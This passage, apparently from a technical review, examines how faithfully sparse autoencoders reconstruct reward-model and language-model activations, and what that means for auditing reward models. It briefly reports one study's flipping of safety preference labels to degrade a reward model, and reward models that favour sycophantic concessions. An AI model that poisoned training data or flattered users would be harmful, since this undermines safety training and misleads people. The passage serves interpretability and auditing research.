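Part of the growth in squared error may only reflect the length of the activations, which tends to increase as successive layers add to them. An activation ten times as long has a squared error 100 times as large at the same FVU. Sun and colleagues report raw squared error rather than FVU, so the orders-of-magnitude rise could overstate how much worse the later SAEs are. Length does not explain the erratic score changes, however, because the normalisation inside each later layer removes most differences in length.

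To help separate the explanations, one could replace the base model's activations with reconstructions at the same late layers and measure how much its next-word predictions worsen. If reconstructions at layer 20 degraded the reward model's output but not the base model's, reward training would probably be the cause. An SAE trained on the reward model's own activations at that layer should then do much better. However, Riggs and Brinkmann trained SAEs on an older reward model's own activations in 2024, and their layer-20 SAE was still poor. Late-layer reconstructions can therefore fail even without a mismatch between models.

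Low reconstruction error on the base model is not enough to predict how well an SAE will transfer. Sun and colleagues compared the SAEs for whole activations with a second Llama Scope set, made for the outputs of the MLP sublayers alone. Both sets had low error on the base model, but on the reward model the MLP set gave less stable scores and more erratic numbers of active features. This is surprising because replacing one sublayer's output leaves the contributions of earlier layers intact, so one would expect it to do less damage.

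Features that transfer between reward models can have different effects in each. Sun and colleagues chose ten formatting features on the Skywork model and switched off the same ten in five other reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that asks reward models to choose the better of two answers, the Tulu reward model's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4% on pairs with identical formatting. When they chose the ten features on Tulu itself, accuracy was 73.6%. The Skywork features evidently also carried something else that Tulu used, which Sun and colleagues suggest was signals of clarity or structure.

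The text used to train an SAE also matters, even when the SAE is trained on the right model. Shi and colleagues trained an SAE on their own reward model's activations, first on general web text and then on preference data about safety. They used its safety features to find the most safety-relevant preference pairs, flipped the labels on 0.5% of the data and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on safety questions fell from 92.3% to 83.1%. When they skipped the second stage of SAE training, the same procedure lowered accuracy only to 91.1%, so the features learned from general text were much worse at identifying safety-relevant pairs. With 5% of the labels flipped, the difference nearly disappeared (71.8% against 73.8%). These results suggest that an SAE trained only on general text can represent a reward model's specialised distinctions weakly, although the experiment did not measure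 reconstruction error.

### The debiasing result and its missing control

SteerRM's main result concerns accuracy on RM-Bench, which pairs each prompt with correct and incorrect answers in several styles. The correct answer is formatted better than the incorrect one on the Easy split, the same on the Normal split, and worse on the Hard split. A reward model that ignored formatting would do about equally well on all three.

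To find formatting features, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, each paired with a copy that had the same wording but no markup. They ranked features by how much and how consistently their strength rose under Markdown, and took the top ten across layers 0 to 9. During scoring, they set these ten features to zero and decoded the rest.

Across six reward models, accuracy on the Hard split rose by 7.3 points on average, with gains of 3.4 to 10.3. It fell by 5.1 points on the Easy split and by 1.0 on the Normal split. The Easy loss is largely expected, because the edit removes a shortcut that happened to give the right answer there. The method also worked on a small Gemma-based reward model with Gemma Scope SAEs, where Hard accuracy rose by 5.7 points and Easy accuracy fell by 4.3.

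A variant of the method countered the Skywork model's preference for politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong answers lowered the model's accuracy on 200 questions from 65.5% to 61.0%. Switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

These results look like evidence about ten features, but the edit does more than remove them. With $S$ the set of chosen features and $e$ the reconstruction error, the activation that the reward model receives is

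$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i - e$$

The edit subtracts both the chosen features and the reconstruction error, so it also removes any formatting preference or useful information in the error.

The obvious control is to leave $S$ empty, which runs the model on plain reconstructions at the same layers. Sun and colleagues report how much this changes scores on WildChat, but they don't report the model's accuracy on RM-Bench under this control. When they varied the number of features, they tried 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50, but not zero.

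If the control left the Skywork model's Hard accuracy at its original 47.3%, the whole gain of 9.2 points would require switching off the features. If the control raised Hard accuracy to 52%, about half the gain would come from discarding the error, which would mean that the error had contained part of the formatting preference. A second run could subtract only the features and add the error back. Comparing it with the control would show whether the two removals act independently.

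An experiment with another purpose is a partial substitute. Sun and colleagues repeated the feature selection with fewer pairs of formatted and plain answers. Each time, they selected ten features and decoded the rest. The table gives the Skywork model's accuracy.

| Edit | Features shared with the main run | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Features from 500 pairs (main run) | 10 of 10 | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
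| Features from 100 pairs | 6 of 10 | 88.0% | 75.1% | 48.7% |
| Features from 50 pairs | 3 of 10 | 80.8% | 70.3% | 48.1% |

When SteerRM used the features chosen from 100 pairs, no split's score changed by more than 1.4 points, even though the model was running on reconstructions. Discarding the reconstruction error is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 9.2-point gain on the Hard split. The comparison is imperfect because SteerRM edits only the layers that contain a chosen feature, typically three to five, so choosing different features can change which layers it edits. The effects of discarding the error and removing the features could also have cancelled each other out.

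Both answers in the Normal split have the same formatting, so removing formatting features should matter little there. The average loss of 1.0 point on this split is the net effect of everything the edit removes. This is another rough indication that the reconstruction error in the edited layers contains little that helps the model distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Accuracy can miss changes in the model's preferences, though. If discarding the error turned 3% of the pairs from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same even though the model's preference had changed on 6% of the pairs. An auditor wants to know how often the model prefers the same answer with reconstructed activations as with the original ones, whether or not that answer is correct.

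SteerRM also leaves special tokens unchanged, such as the markers for the beginning and end of the text. This is sensible for debiasing, but any information already on those tokens bypasses the SAE. The score comes from the last token, which may well be a special one. A control run that skipped the same tokens would therefore be a slightly lenient test of the SAE.

Sun and colleagues compared SteerRM with a method that uses no SAE. They averaged the difference between activations on formatted and plain answers, then subtracted that average from the activations at each layer they edited. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. They conclude that the average difference mixes formatting with content and that sparse features separate the two.

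The result favours SteerRM, but the alternative is crude because it subtracts the same vector from every answer, even those without formatting. On the Skywork model, Easy accuracy dropped to 20.8% while Hard accuracy rose to 81.5%, so the subtraction reversed the preference for formatting instead of removing it. A weaker subtraction might have done better. We also cannot tell from the comparison what the reconstruction error contained.

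### Ablations that left part of the gap

In 2024, Riggs and Brinkmann removed the features that seemed responsible for a reward gap and checked whether the gap closed. Their reward model was based on GPT-J, a language model from 2021, and trained on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the activations at layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20.

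Removing every feature in turn would have taken tens of thousands of runs per batch of text, so Riggs and Brinkmann first estimated the features' effects with attribution patching, which uses the gradient of the reward to approximate how much the score would change if a feature were absent. They applied it to the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest gaps, out of about 155,000, and kept the 300 features with the largest estimated effects. They then removed these one at a time and ran the model again. They also wrote their own test answers to check what the most important features did.

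The features affected the reward model's scores, and many of the effects reflected poorly on the model. One feature fired on "I don't know", and removing that feature raised the score of an answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Others lowered the score of answers that contained web addresses or repeated text. The score rose when an answer included "Thank you. No problem!" or conceded that the user was right, even when the user was wrong.

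Removing the features usually eliminated only part of the difference in reward. Web addresses still lowered an answer's reward after Riggs and Brinkmann removed the five features with the largest effects on that penalty. Two features accounted for most of the penalty for repeated text, but some of it remained even after Riggs and Brinkmann removed the next few features on the list. Removing three features reduced the reward for conceding an error but did not eliminate it. Removing the four features for thanks returned the score to that of the plain answer in only two of the test answers.

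Reconstruction error could produce this pattern. Subtracting a feature's contribution from an activation leaves the error in place, so if the error also encodes that an answer contains a web address, the penalty persists. But several other explanations are at least as likely.

The search may have missed features that matter for a handwritten test answer, because it relied on an approximation, covered only the pairs with extreme gaps, and stopped at 300 candidates. Riggs and Brinkmann acknowledge that they did not find all the features relevant to the reward. Many of the web-address features also pointed in similar directions, which suggests that the SAE had split one concept among more features than the researchers removed.

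The test answers may have differed in more than the property under study. Riggs and Brinkmann noticed that punctuation alone changed the score, and adding a web address to an answer also changes its length and punctuation. Removing the web-address features should not close the part of the score gap caused by a missing full stop. An earlier layer may also already have copied information about the web address to tokens where the removed features do not fire, so that information could still affect the score.

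A direct check would use the same test answers, keep every feature and discard the reconstruction error. If answers with web addresses still lost as much reward, the error would not be needed to explain the penalty left after removing features. If the penalty shrank to the amount the removed features accounted for, the error would be the likely source of the rest.

Reconstruction error is a more serious concern at layer 20, where the SAE had a very high fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Riggs and Brinkmann were puzzled that its reconstructions also had a high cosine similarity with the activations, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction. Both values can be high because calculating FVU involves subtracting the average activation, while calculating cosine similarity does not.

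Suppose every activation is either $(100, 3)$ or $(100, -3)$, and the SAE always returns $(100, 0)$. The cosine similarity is above 0.999, but the FVU is 1 because the SAE has lost everything that distinguishes one text from another. A reward gap depends only on those differences, so the high FVU is more relevant to an audit than the high cosine similarity.

Riggs and Brinkmann's evidence is now mainly of historical interest because their reward model was weak by current standards, and they expected it to have learned cruder preferences than a commercial one. But they also proposed training SAEs to preserve the reward as well as the activations, which Beigi and colleagues later did.

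### Fidelity in other studies

Other work with SAEs on reward models has mostly judged the features by how useful they are and gives few figures on what the SAEs leave out.

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem instead of the finished answer. They trained an SAE on every layer of two such models and looked for features that were unusually strong or weak on wrong steps that scored highly. To neutralise one of these features, they set it to a range of values, decoded each version, ran the reward model on the result, and averaged the scores, weighted by how common each value was. Using the adjusted scores to choose between solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH (competition problems) and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K (primary-school problems).

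The SAEs in this study were hardly sparse. At layer 16 of one reward model, about 3,600 features were active on average after training, although the activation itself has only 4,096 numbers. By comparison, 34 to 50 were active in the early layers of the Skywork model. With about 3,600 features active, a small reconstruction error would not be surprising, and nobody could read through all the features behind a single score. Song and colleagues plot the falling training loss for this SAE but give no FVU and no score for unedited reconstructions.

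Song and colleagues include a control that may partly fill the gap. Editing the suspect features lowered the scores of the wrong steps by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while applying the same edit to arbitrarily chosen features barely changed the scores. Both edits pass the activations through the same decoder and therefore discard the same error. They do not specify whether they measured the changes from the reward model's original scores or from its scores on unedited reconstructions. If they used the original scores, the control shows that the error had almost no effect on the scores. If they used the unedited reconstructions, the error was present on both sides of each comparison, so neither result measures its effect.

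Shi and colleagues also give no reconstruction error or replacement score in their main results. In a steering experiment on 20 preference pairs, they multiplied the strength of one safety feature by five, and the preferred answers' scores rose by an average of 1.04 units. This rise is due to the feature alone only if the rest of the activation, including the reconstruction error, stayed the same. Otherwise, it also includes the effect of reconstruction. That effect was about as large as this rise in the Skywork model, although the two models' score scales may differ.

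Beigi and colleagues went further than a replacement test by training language models on a score with no error term. In the simplest version of their method, the reward is the sum of the contributions from every feature except those linked to reward hacking. They used a second reward model as a proxy for true quality. Its scores averaged 3.52 for language models trained in the ordinary way and 4.21 for those trained further on the feature-only reward.

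The features therefore carried enough of the reward to be useful in training. The error may still have mattered, because the further training began from a language model that had already learned from the full reward, and it penalised moving far from that model. Anything the error had contributed to the model's behaviour could have survived. Comparing a language model trained from the start on the feature-only reward with one trained on the substitute's full score would be a better test of whether the error matters.

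The more recent *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses SAEs to detect and reduce changes in a reward model's preferences when someone rewords an answer without altering its meaning. Like SteerRM, it leaves the reward model's parameters unchanged.

Two wordings of the same answer can differ in their reconstruction errors as well as in their features. If a rewording changes the score by two units and 1.2 of them come from the error, switching off unstable features while leaving the error in place could remove at most the other 0.8. Running the reward model on reconstructions of both wordings would remove the 1.2 without anyone having to identify a feature, and would show how much of the change comes from the error and how much from the features.

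## Tests that put reconstructed activations into language models

Researchers have run replacement tests on far more language models than reward models. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the usual measure of its quality is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The test measures how much this loss changes when reconstructions replace the activations at one layer.

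### Loss recovered

A rise of 0.2 in the loss is hard to judge without a yardstick. The usual one is zero ablation, which replaces every activation at the layer with zeros. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, define the loss recovered as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's loss, $H^*$ the loss with reconstructions and $H_0$ the loss with zeros. The result is 1 if the reconstructions do no harm and 0 if they are no better than zeros. It is negative if they are worse. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this formula as its measure of fidelity.

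An SAE can recover a high percentage of the loss and still make the model much worse if zero ablation raises the loss enormously. The table shows this for an intact model with a loss of 2.3 and an SAE that recovers 95%, using three invented values for the loss under zero ablation. The last column uses the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens.

| Loss with zeros | Rise in loss at 95% recovered | Fall in the probability of the correct token |
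|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 7.3 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 12.3 | 0.50 | 39% |

The last row is plausible. Assigning equal probability to 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, and setting one layer's activations to zero erases everything the earlier layers computed about the text.

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that the percentage of loss recovered can make reconstructions look better than they are. This percentage is 0% when zeros replace the activations and 100% when the model is intact. Their largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on GPT-4. But with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power, which is the measure they prefer. The two measures differ so much because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. If ten times the computing power lowers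 the loss by 0.2, then reconstructions that raise it by 0.2 cancel that gain. Yet if replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss by 10, the same reconstructions still recover 98% of the loss.

Loss also does not measure how a model divides probability among the wrong tokens. If the intact model and the altered one both give the correct token a probability of 30% but favour different wrong tokens, their losses are equal. Many researchers therefore also report the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every token.

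### The error floor

Gao and colleagues also measured how reconstruction error falls as SAEs grow. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, with $n$ features of which $k$ are active, they fitted

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

where $L$ is the FVU. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on $n$, so it acts as a floor. With their values of $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$, the floor is about 0.20 at 32 active features and 0.18 at 128. At 16 million features and $k = 32$, the formula gives a total of 0.30, two thirds of which is the floor.

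The floor is an extrapolation, and the formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the length of the activation. Gao and colleagues, who had not expected a floor, suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or in the extreme case noise, that a sparse dictionary cannot capture. Losing noise would have little effect on a reward model's judgment, but losing other structure might have a large one. Either way, an auditor cannot count on a bigger dictionary to bring the error close to zero. Larger language models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

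Within one family of SAEs, reconstruction error predicts how much the language model's loss rises. When Gao and colleagues fixed $k$ and varied only the dictionary size, the rise in loss followed a power law in the squared error. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than SAEs with other sparsity rules.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) compares SAEs with eight active features at a middle layer of two Pythia models. The SAE explained 96% of the variance in the larger model and 81% in the smaller, yet its reconstructions raised the loss by 76% in the larger model and 66% in the smaller. Nearly all of the variance in the larger model's layer lay along one direction, which is the distortion that Delisle and Tan describe. Undertraining may explain part of the result. Training five times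 as long halved the increase in loss for the smaller model, and in a similar comparison with 32 active features, training ten times as long reversed the order of the two models.

### Comparing SAE errors with random errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the direction of a reconstruction error matters as well as its size, using SAEs for GPT-2 small and about 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee replaced each activation with its reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original, and measured the KL divergence from the unmodified model's predictions.

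Reconstructions of a whole layer's activations changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. The difference remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, so it did not come from errors building up across tokens. Correcting the length of the reconstructions did not remove it either. For SAEs on the outputs of attention sublayers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the errors pathological and warned that reducing their size might not make SAEs more faithful.

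Another possibility is that the random points were unusually harmless. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but a random error is equally likely to point in any direction. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, on average only 1/768 of a random error's squared length lies along any one direction that later layers use.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They reproduced Gurnee's result, then made more realistic random errors by taking the difference between two unrelated activations and scaling it to the length of the SAE's error. They used both real activations and artificial ones with the same mean and covariance. Compared with these random errors, the SAE's errors no longer looked unusually harmful on average. The match was close at layer 6, but results varied considerably between layers,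 and they could not explain why. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the follow-up work made Gurnee's effect disappear, which is slightly too strong given the variation between layers.

Both comparisons correspond to values of $q$ in the earlier formula for a reward model's final layer, FVU × $q/p$, where $p$ and $q$ measure how much the activation and the error vary along the reward direction relative to the average direction. Gurnee's evenly spread random error has $q = 1$. Lee and Heimersheim's has $q = p$, because it varies in the same directions as the activations. If FVU is 10% and both $p$ and $q$ are 10, the SAE's error has ten times the variance of Gurnee's random error along the reward direction and the same variance as Lee and Heimersheim's. The resulting error in the reward would have 10% of the reward's variance.

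If SAE errors in reward models resemble those in GPT-2, FVU is a reasonable first guess at the error's share of the score. It is only a guess because Lee and Heimersheim averaged over many tokens and the whole vocabulary, and the loss along one particular direction could be much smaller or larger.

Averages also hide large differences between tokens. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, some reconstructions did about as much damage as the random points and others did far more. Token frequency did not predict the damage.

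An SAE can be trained so that its errors have little effect on the model's output. Lee and Heimersheim also examined end-to-end SAEs, which Dan Braun and colleagues had trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of only its activations. These SAEs make large reconstruction errors, but the errors have little effect on the predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the errors, the predictions changed little until the errors reached a length of about 50, compared with an average distance of 82 between two activations. Beigi and colleagues used a reward penalty for a similar purpose when training their SAE.

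### How much the public SAEs leave out

Delisle and Tan measured the FVU of several public SAEs on the language models for which developers had made them:

| SAE collection | Layer | Dictionary size | Active features | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (Llama-3.1-8B) | 6 | 128k | 35 | 33% |
| Llama Scope (Llama-3.1-8B) | 16 | 128k | 35 | 32% |
| Llama Scope (Llama-3.1-8B) | 27 | 128k | 32 | 36% |
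| Gemma Scope (Gemma-2-2B) | 6 | 16k | 38 | 23% |
| Gemma Scope (Gemma-2-2B) | 6 | 64k | 118 | 12% |

The Llama Scope SAEs that researchers have used on reward models miss about a third of the variance even in the original language model.

These figures help explain why the same SAEs fail in the later layers of the Skywork reward model. On the base model, FVU and the number of active features barely change between layers 6 and 27, so larger activation norms probably account for most of the growth in squared error that Sun and colleagues reported. Larger norms do not explain the erratic scores and feature counts, so reward training is a more plausible cause of those. The choice of tokens could also contribute, because Llama Scope excludes start, end and padding tokens, and an SAE may reconstruct them badly if a test includes them.

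Loss figures for recent SAEs look much better than their FVU figures. For Qwen3-8B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE with about 64,000 features, 87 of them active, recovered 98.9% of the loss. Loss recovery can also improve in later layers. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), reconstructions for Qwen3-1.7B preserved the loss poorly in layers 2 to 4 and then gradually better through layer 27. One likely reason is that fewer layers remain to amplify an error.

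*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 50 or 100 active features per token. Anyone who turns one of these models into a reward model can run a replacement test without training an SAE.

### Whether fidelity predicts usefulness

An SAE could preserve a model's behaviour and still have features that are useless to an auditor. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a dictionary with unlimited entries has one for every possible activation. It would reconstruct them all perfectly with one active feature per token, but would give no insight into the model.

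Karvonen and colleagues tested how fidelity relates to usefulness by training over 200 SAEs of seven types, mostly on Gemma-2-2B, and scoring them on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries to keep general features alongside narrow ones, were slightly worse than the best types at preserving the language model's loss. At common sparsity levels, however, they came first on five of the eight measures, including absorption. Larger dictionaries preserved loss better but had more absorption in every type, though the increase was small for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that fidelity is necessary but not sufficient for an SAE to be useful.

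Later work weakens part of this evidence. Chanin (2026), who helped create the benchmark, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two of the tests on which Matryoshka SAEs did best were unreliable. The first, spurious correlation removal, checks whether deleting a few features removes a bias from a classifier. The second, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether deleting the features for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact. When Chanin deleted 500 features at a time, scores on both tests fell as SAE training progressed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

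Noise is also a problem. On targeted probe perturbation with 50 deleted features, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. A test this noisy would correlate weakly with fidelity even if fidelity and usefulness were closely linked. Squared error separated good SAEs from bad ones more clearly than any other measure.

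Chanin did not audit the absorption test, where there is further evidence of a conflict with fidelity. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, training an SAE for Qwen3-8B on 500 million tokens instead of 5 million raised the loss recovered from 98.4% to 98.9%, but also raised the absorption rate from 2.6% to 12.0%. Choosing between these two SAEs by loss recovered would give a slightly smaller error but noticeably less dependable features. Google's developers made the opposite trade, using a version of the Matryoshka loss partly because it reduces absorption, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

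### Replacing several layers at once

An audit may need features from several layers, and SteerRM already edits three to five layers. Errors at different layers can interact, so testing one layer at a time may not predict the combined damage.

Poduval and colleagues designed *ReSAE* for this situation. Much of the activation at a later layer is predictable from an earlier one, and ordinary SAEs use features to represent that predictable part again. ReSAE first predicts the later activation with a fitted linear map and a constant, then trains the SAE only on what the prediction misses. It adds the SAE's output to the prediction to reconstruct the full activation.

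On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, ReSAE explained 78.0–86.4% of the variance, compared with 82.3–90.2% for ordinary SAEs. But ReSAE preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs did when every SAE received the original model's activations. With 320 active features per layer, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the intact model. This increase of 0.138 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 13%.

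This figure comes from a less demanding test than "four layers replaced" suggests. The reconstruction at the last of the four layers overwrites the effects of the earlier replacements, so damage to the forward pass cannot accumulate if the SAE there works from the original activation. ReSAE does, however, carry errors forward through its linear predictions.

Poduval and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which each SAE receives activations that earlier replacements have already altered. On Gemma-2-9B, ReSAE raised the loss by 0.026–0.058 in the easier test and by 0.743–1.093 in the harder one. A rise of 0.743 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than half. Ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.591–2.371 in the harder test. On Pythia, however, ordinary SAEs beat ReSAE in the harder test when few features were active.

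SteerRM also applies its edits in sequence, so the harder test is the relevant one for this use. In Pythia, replacing all four layers together with ordinary SAEs' reconstructions did much less harm than the sum of the harms from replacing each layer separately, so an auditor cannot get a reward model's total error by adding the errors of individual layers.

### When feature effects add up

Even without reconstruction error, an auditor who measures each feature's effect on the output still has to know whether the effect of several features together equals the sum of their individual effects. Ma, Mei and Sala studied this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features, removed 384 different subsets of them, and recorded how the model's output changed. They fitted a sum of individual effects to 256 of the subsets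 and tested it on the other 128. The additivity residual is the share of the variation that this sum does not explain.

Adding up individual effects worked well for six simple tasks in three language models, with a median residual between 1.5% and 8.2%, though it usually worked less well at earlier layers. It worked poorly for steering, where researchers add features to the activations instead of removing ones already there. When Ma and colleagues combined 16 steering features to change Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on exam questions, individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Including interactions between pairs reduced this to 39%.

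The residual also correlated more strongly than FVU with mistakes about joint effects. In the six-SAE comparison where FVU did not track errors in the predicted direction of an effect, the residual's rank correlation with those errors was 0.27 to 0.43. For a second kind of mistake, choosing a combination of features worse than the best available, the correlations were 0.20 to 0.24 for the residual and 0.01 to 0.03 for FVU.

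FVU is still relevant to an audit, because Ma and colleagues kept the reconstruction error in the activation throughout, so the model never lost the information it contained. Their result concerns how features combine, and an SAE could pass their test even if most of a reward signal were in its reconstruction error. For a reward model, the test matters mainly at middle layers, because the additivity residual is zero at the final layer when the normalisation is held fixed.

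### What carries over to reward models

The problem with the zero-ablation baseline largely disappears in a reward model. In a Llama-type model, replacing every token's activation with zeros gives all answers the same score, so the preference loss is 0.69, the same as guessing. If the intact model's loss is 0.30 and reconstructions raise it to 0.34, they recover 90% of the difference between the intact model and the baseline. The missing 10% is only 0.04 because the baseline loss comes from guessing, and not from a broken model's confident mistakes, which would make it higher.

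But preference loss, like accuracy, measures agreement with human labels, not with the original model. Suppose a model prefers a badly reasoned, neatly formatted answer, with a gap of −2 and a loss of 2.13. If the SAE drops half of the formatting preference, the gap shrinks to −1 and the loss falls to 1.31. Measured by loss recovered, the SAE has improved the model, even though it has lost part of the flaw the auditor was looking for. Comparing the reconstructed gaps with the original gaps avoids this problem.

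Reconstruction error could make reward scores less accurate than we would expect from the language-model figures. Next-token loss is averaged over every token in a text, so a rise of 0.1 could be a rise of 0.01 on 90% of tokens and 0.91 on the rest. A reward model usually computes its score from the activations at one token, so a bad reconstruction there isn't averaged with better ones elsewhere.

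The choice of text also affects the result. Nearby words are enough to predict many tokens, but the quality of an answer may depend on one wrong step several hundred tokens earlier. An SAE could lose information about that step with little effect on average loss. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens and acknowledge that these may be too short to show a model's most interesting behaviour.

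Besides the possible cancelling of errors between two answers to the same prompt, there are two reasons to expect reconstruction error to harm a reward model less than a language model. Next-token prediction depends on many directions in the final activation, one for each token the model might choose, while the reward depends on only one. And if the evidence for a preference is spread over many tokens, later layers can combine it, so independent errors at an earlier layer partly average out before the model computes its score.

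## What the reconstruction error contains

Reconstruction errors of the same size can mean different things for an audit. The error may contain concepts that the model represents but the SAE's dictionary has no feature for, distortions that the SAE introduced by recording the wrong strengths or directions for concepts it does have features for, or both.

### Missing concepts and distorted ones

Suppose a reward model adds 1 unit to the score of any answer that cites a source, and the dictionary has no feature for citations. The error then contributes 1 unit to the score of every answer with a citation and nothing to the others. The auditor's list of features omits this preference, and reading the labels more carefully would not reveal it.

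Suppose the dictionary has a politeness feature with a reward alignment of 0.5. On one answer the feature's strength should be 2, but the SAE records 3. Politeness then seems to contribute 1.5 units of reward instead of 1, and the error contributes −0.5, which offsets the excess. The auditor can see that the reward model favors politeness but overestimates how much it contributes.

Reconstruction error can contain a concept the autoencoder has no feature for, or a distortion of the features it does have. These cases differ in how the error's contribution to the score varies across answers. If a concept is missing, the contribution varies with a property of the text that no feature tracks, while distortion makes it depend on existing features. The error's share of the reward gap can't distinguish the two cases, because the error affects the score in both.

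### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used a related idea to divide the error into a part that a fixed matrix can compute from the activation and a remainder. If an SAE leaves out part of the activation, the error is a copy of what was left out, so it belongs to the first part. In the earlier toy example, the SAE reconstructed $(4, 3, 1)$ as $(4, 3, 0)$. If it always dropped the third number, the error would always equal that number. If it instead got the first number wrong by an amount that depended on which features were active, no fixed matrix could reproduce the error exactly.

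They tested this on the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. On 150,000 of these they fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation, and they measured its accuracy on the rest. Leaving out a constant, this divides the error into

$$e = Bx + e_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

The linear part, $Bx$, explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. Shrinkage could explain only part of this. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but an error caused only by shrinkage would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was about 0.5.

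The size of the error was even easier to predict. In most layers, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. That share fell steeply in the last few layers, where the Skywork reward model forms its preference, so the results from middle layers may not apply to a reward head.

Projecting both parts onto the reward direction gives

$$w_r^\top e = (B^\top w_r)^\top x + w_r^\top e_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

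Like the reward, the first term is a fixed linear readout of the activation. No labelled feature corresponds to it, but an auditor could still compute it for every answer and read the answers where it is largest. If it made up most of the error's contribution, most of the reward missing from the feature list would lie along one known direction. Engels and colleagues studied only language models, so they did not measure how much of the contribution this term makes up.

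### Testing the two parts

Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum of concepts plus a dense remainder, which might be noise or structure that a few directions cannot capture. The SAE's error then has three sources: concepts absent from the dictionary, the dense remainder, and mistakes the SAE makes on concepts it has learned. They suspect that the linear part of the error comes mostly from the first two sources and the nonlinear part mostly from the third.

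They tested whether their method can separate the sources of error by using an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations, because they knew exactly which features these contained. They encoded the reconstructions again with some features hidden, and added random noise either to the input, to imitate a dense remainder, or to the output, to imitate the SAE's mistakes. The method's estimates of the two sources had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added. The method did not work as expected on sums of random vectors, so its success depends on the concepts in real activations being arranged roughly as SAE features are.

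They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma-2-9B SAE, chosen because its two parts were about equal in size. These SAEs explained 46% of the variance in the linear part and 41% in the nonlinear part, so the nonlinear part is not just noise. Features from the linear part were also easier to interpret, scoring about five percentage points higher on an automated test of their descriptions. Both differences fit the proposal but are small.

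A third test suggests that the nonlinear part of the error also matters. Engels and colleagues ran the language model on reconstructions with either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error added back. Each part reduced the model's next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have reduced it slightly more than expected.

Encoder mistakes explain little of the nonlinear error. The encoder computes the active features and their strengths in a single step. When Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower search that picks the best features for each activation one after another, total FVU fell by 3–5% but the nonlinear error barely changed. That error may instead come from wrong feature directions, or from structure in the activations that a sparse sum of directions cannot express.

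### What a larger dictionary removes

If the linear part of the error contains concepts missing from the dictionary, it should shrink as the dictionary grows. Engels and colleagues found that, at the middle layers they examined most closely, a larger dictionary with the same number of active features reduced the linear error and left the nonlinear error about the same. At other layers the nonlinear error also fell somewhat, but they had fewer SAEs to compare there.

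For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with about 60 active features, their fitted curve, as given in the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), is

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

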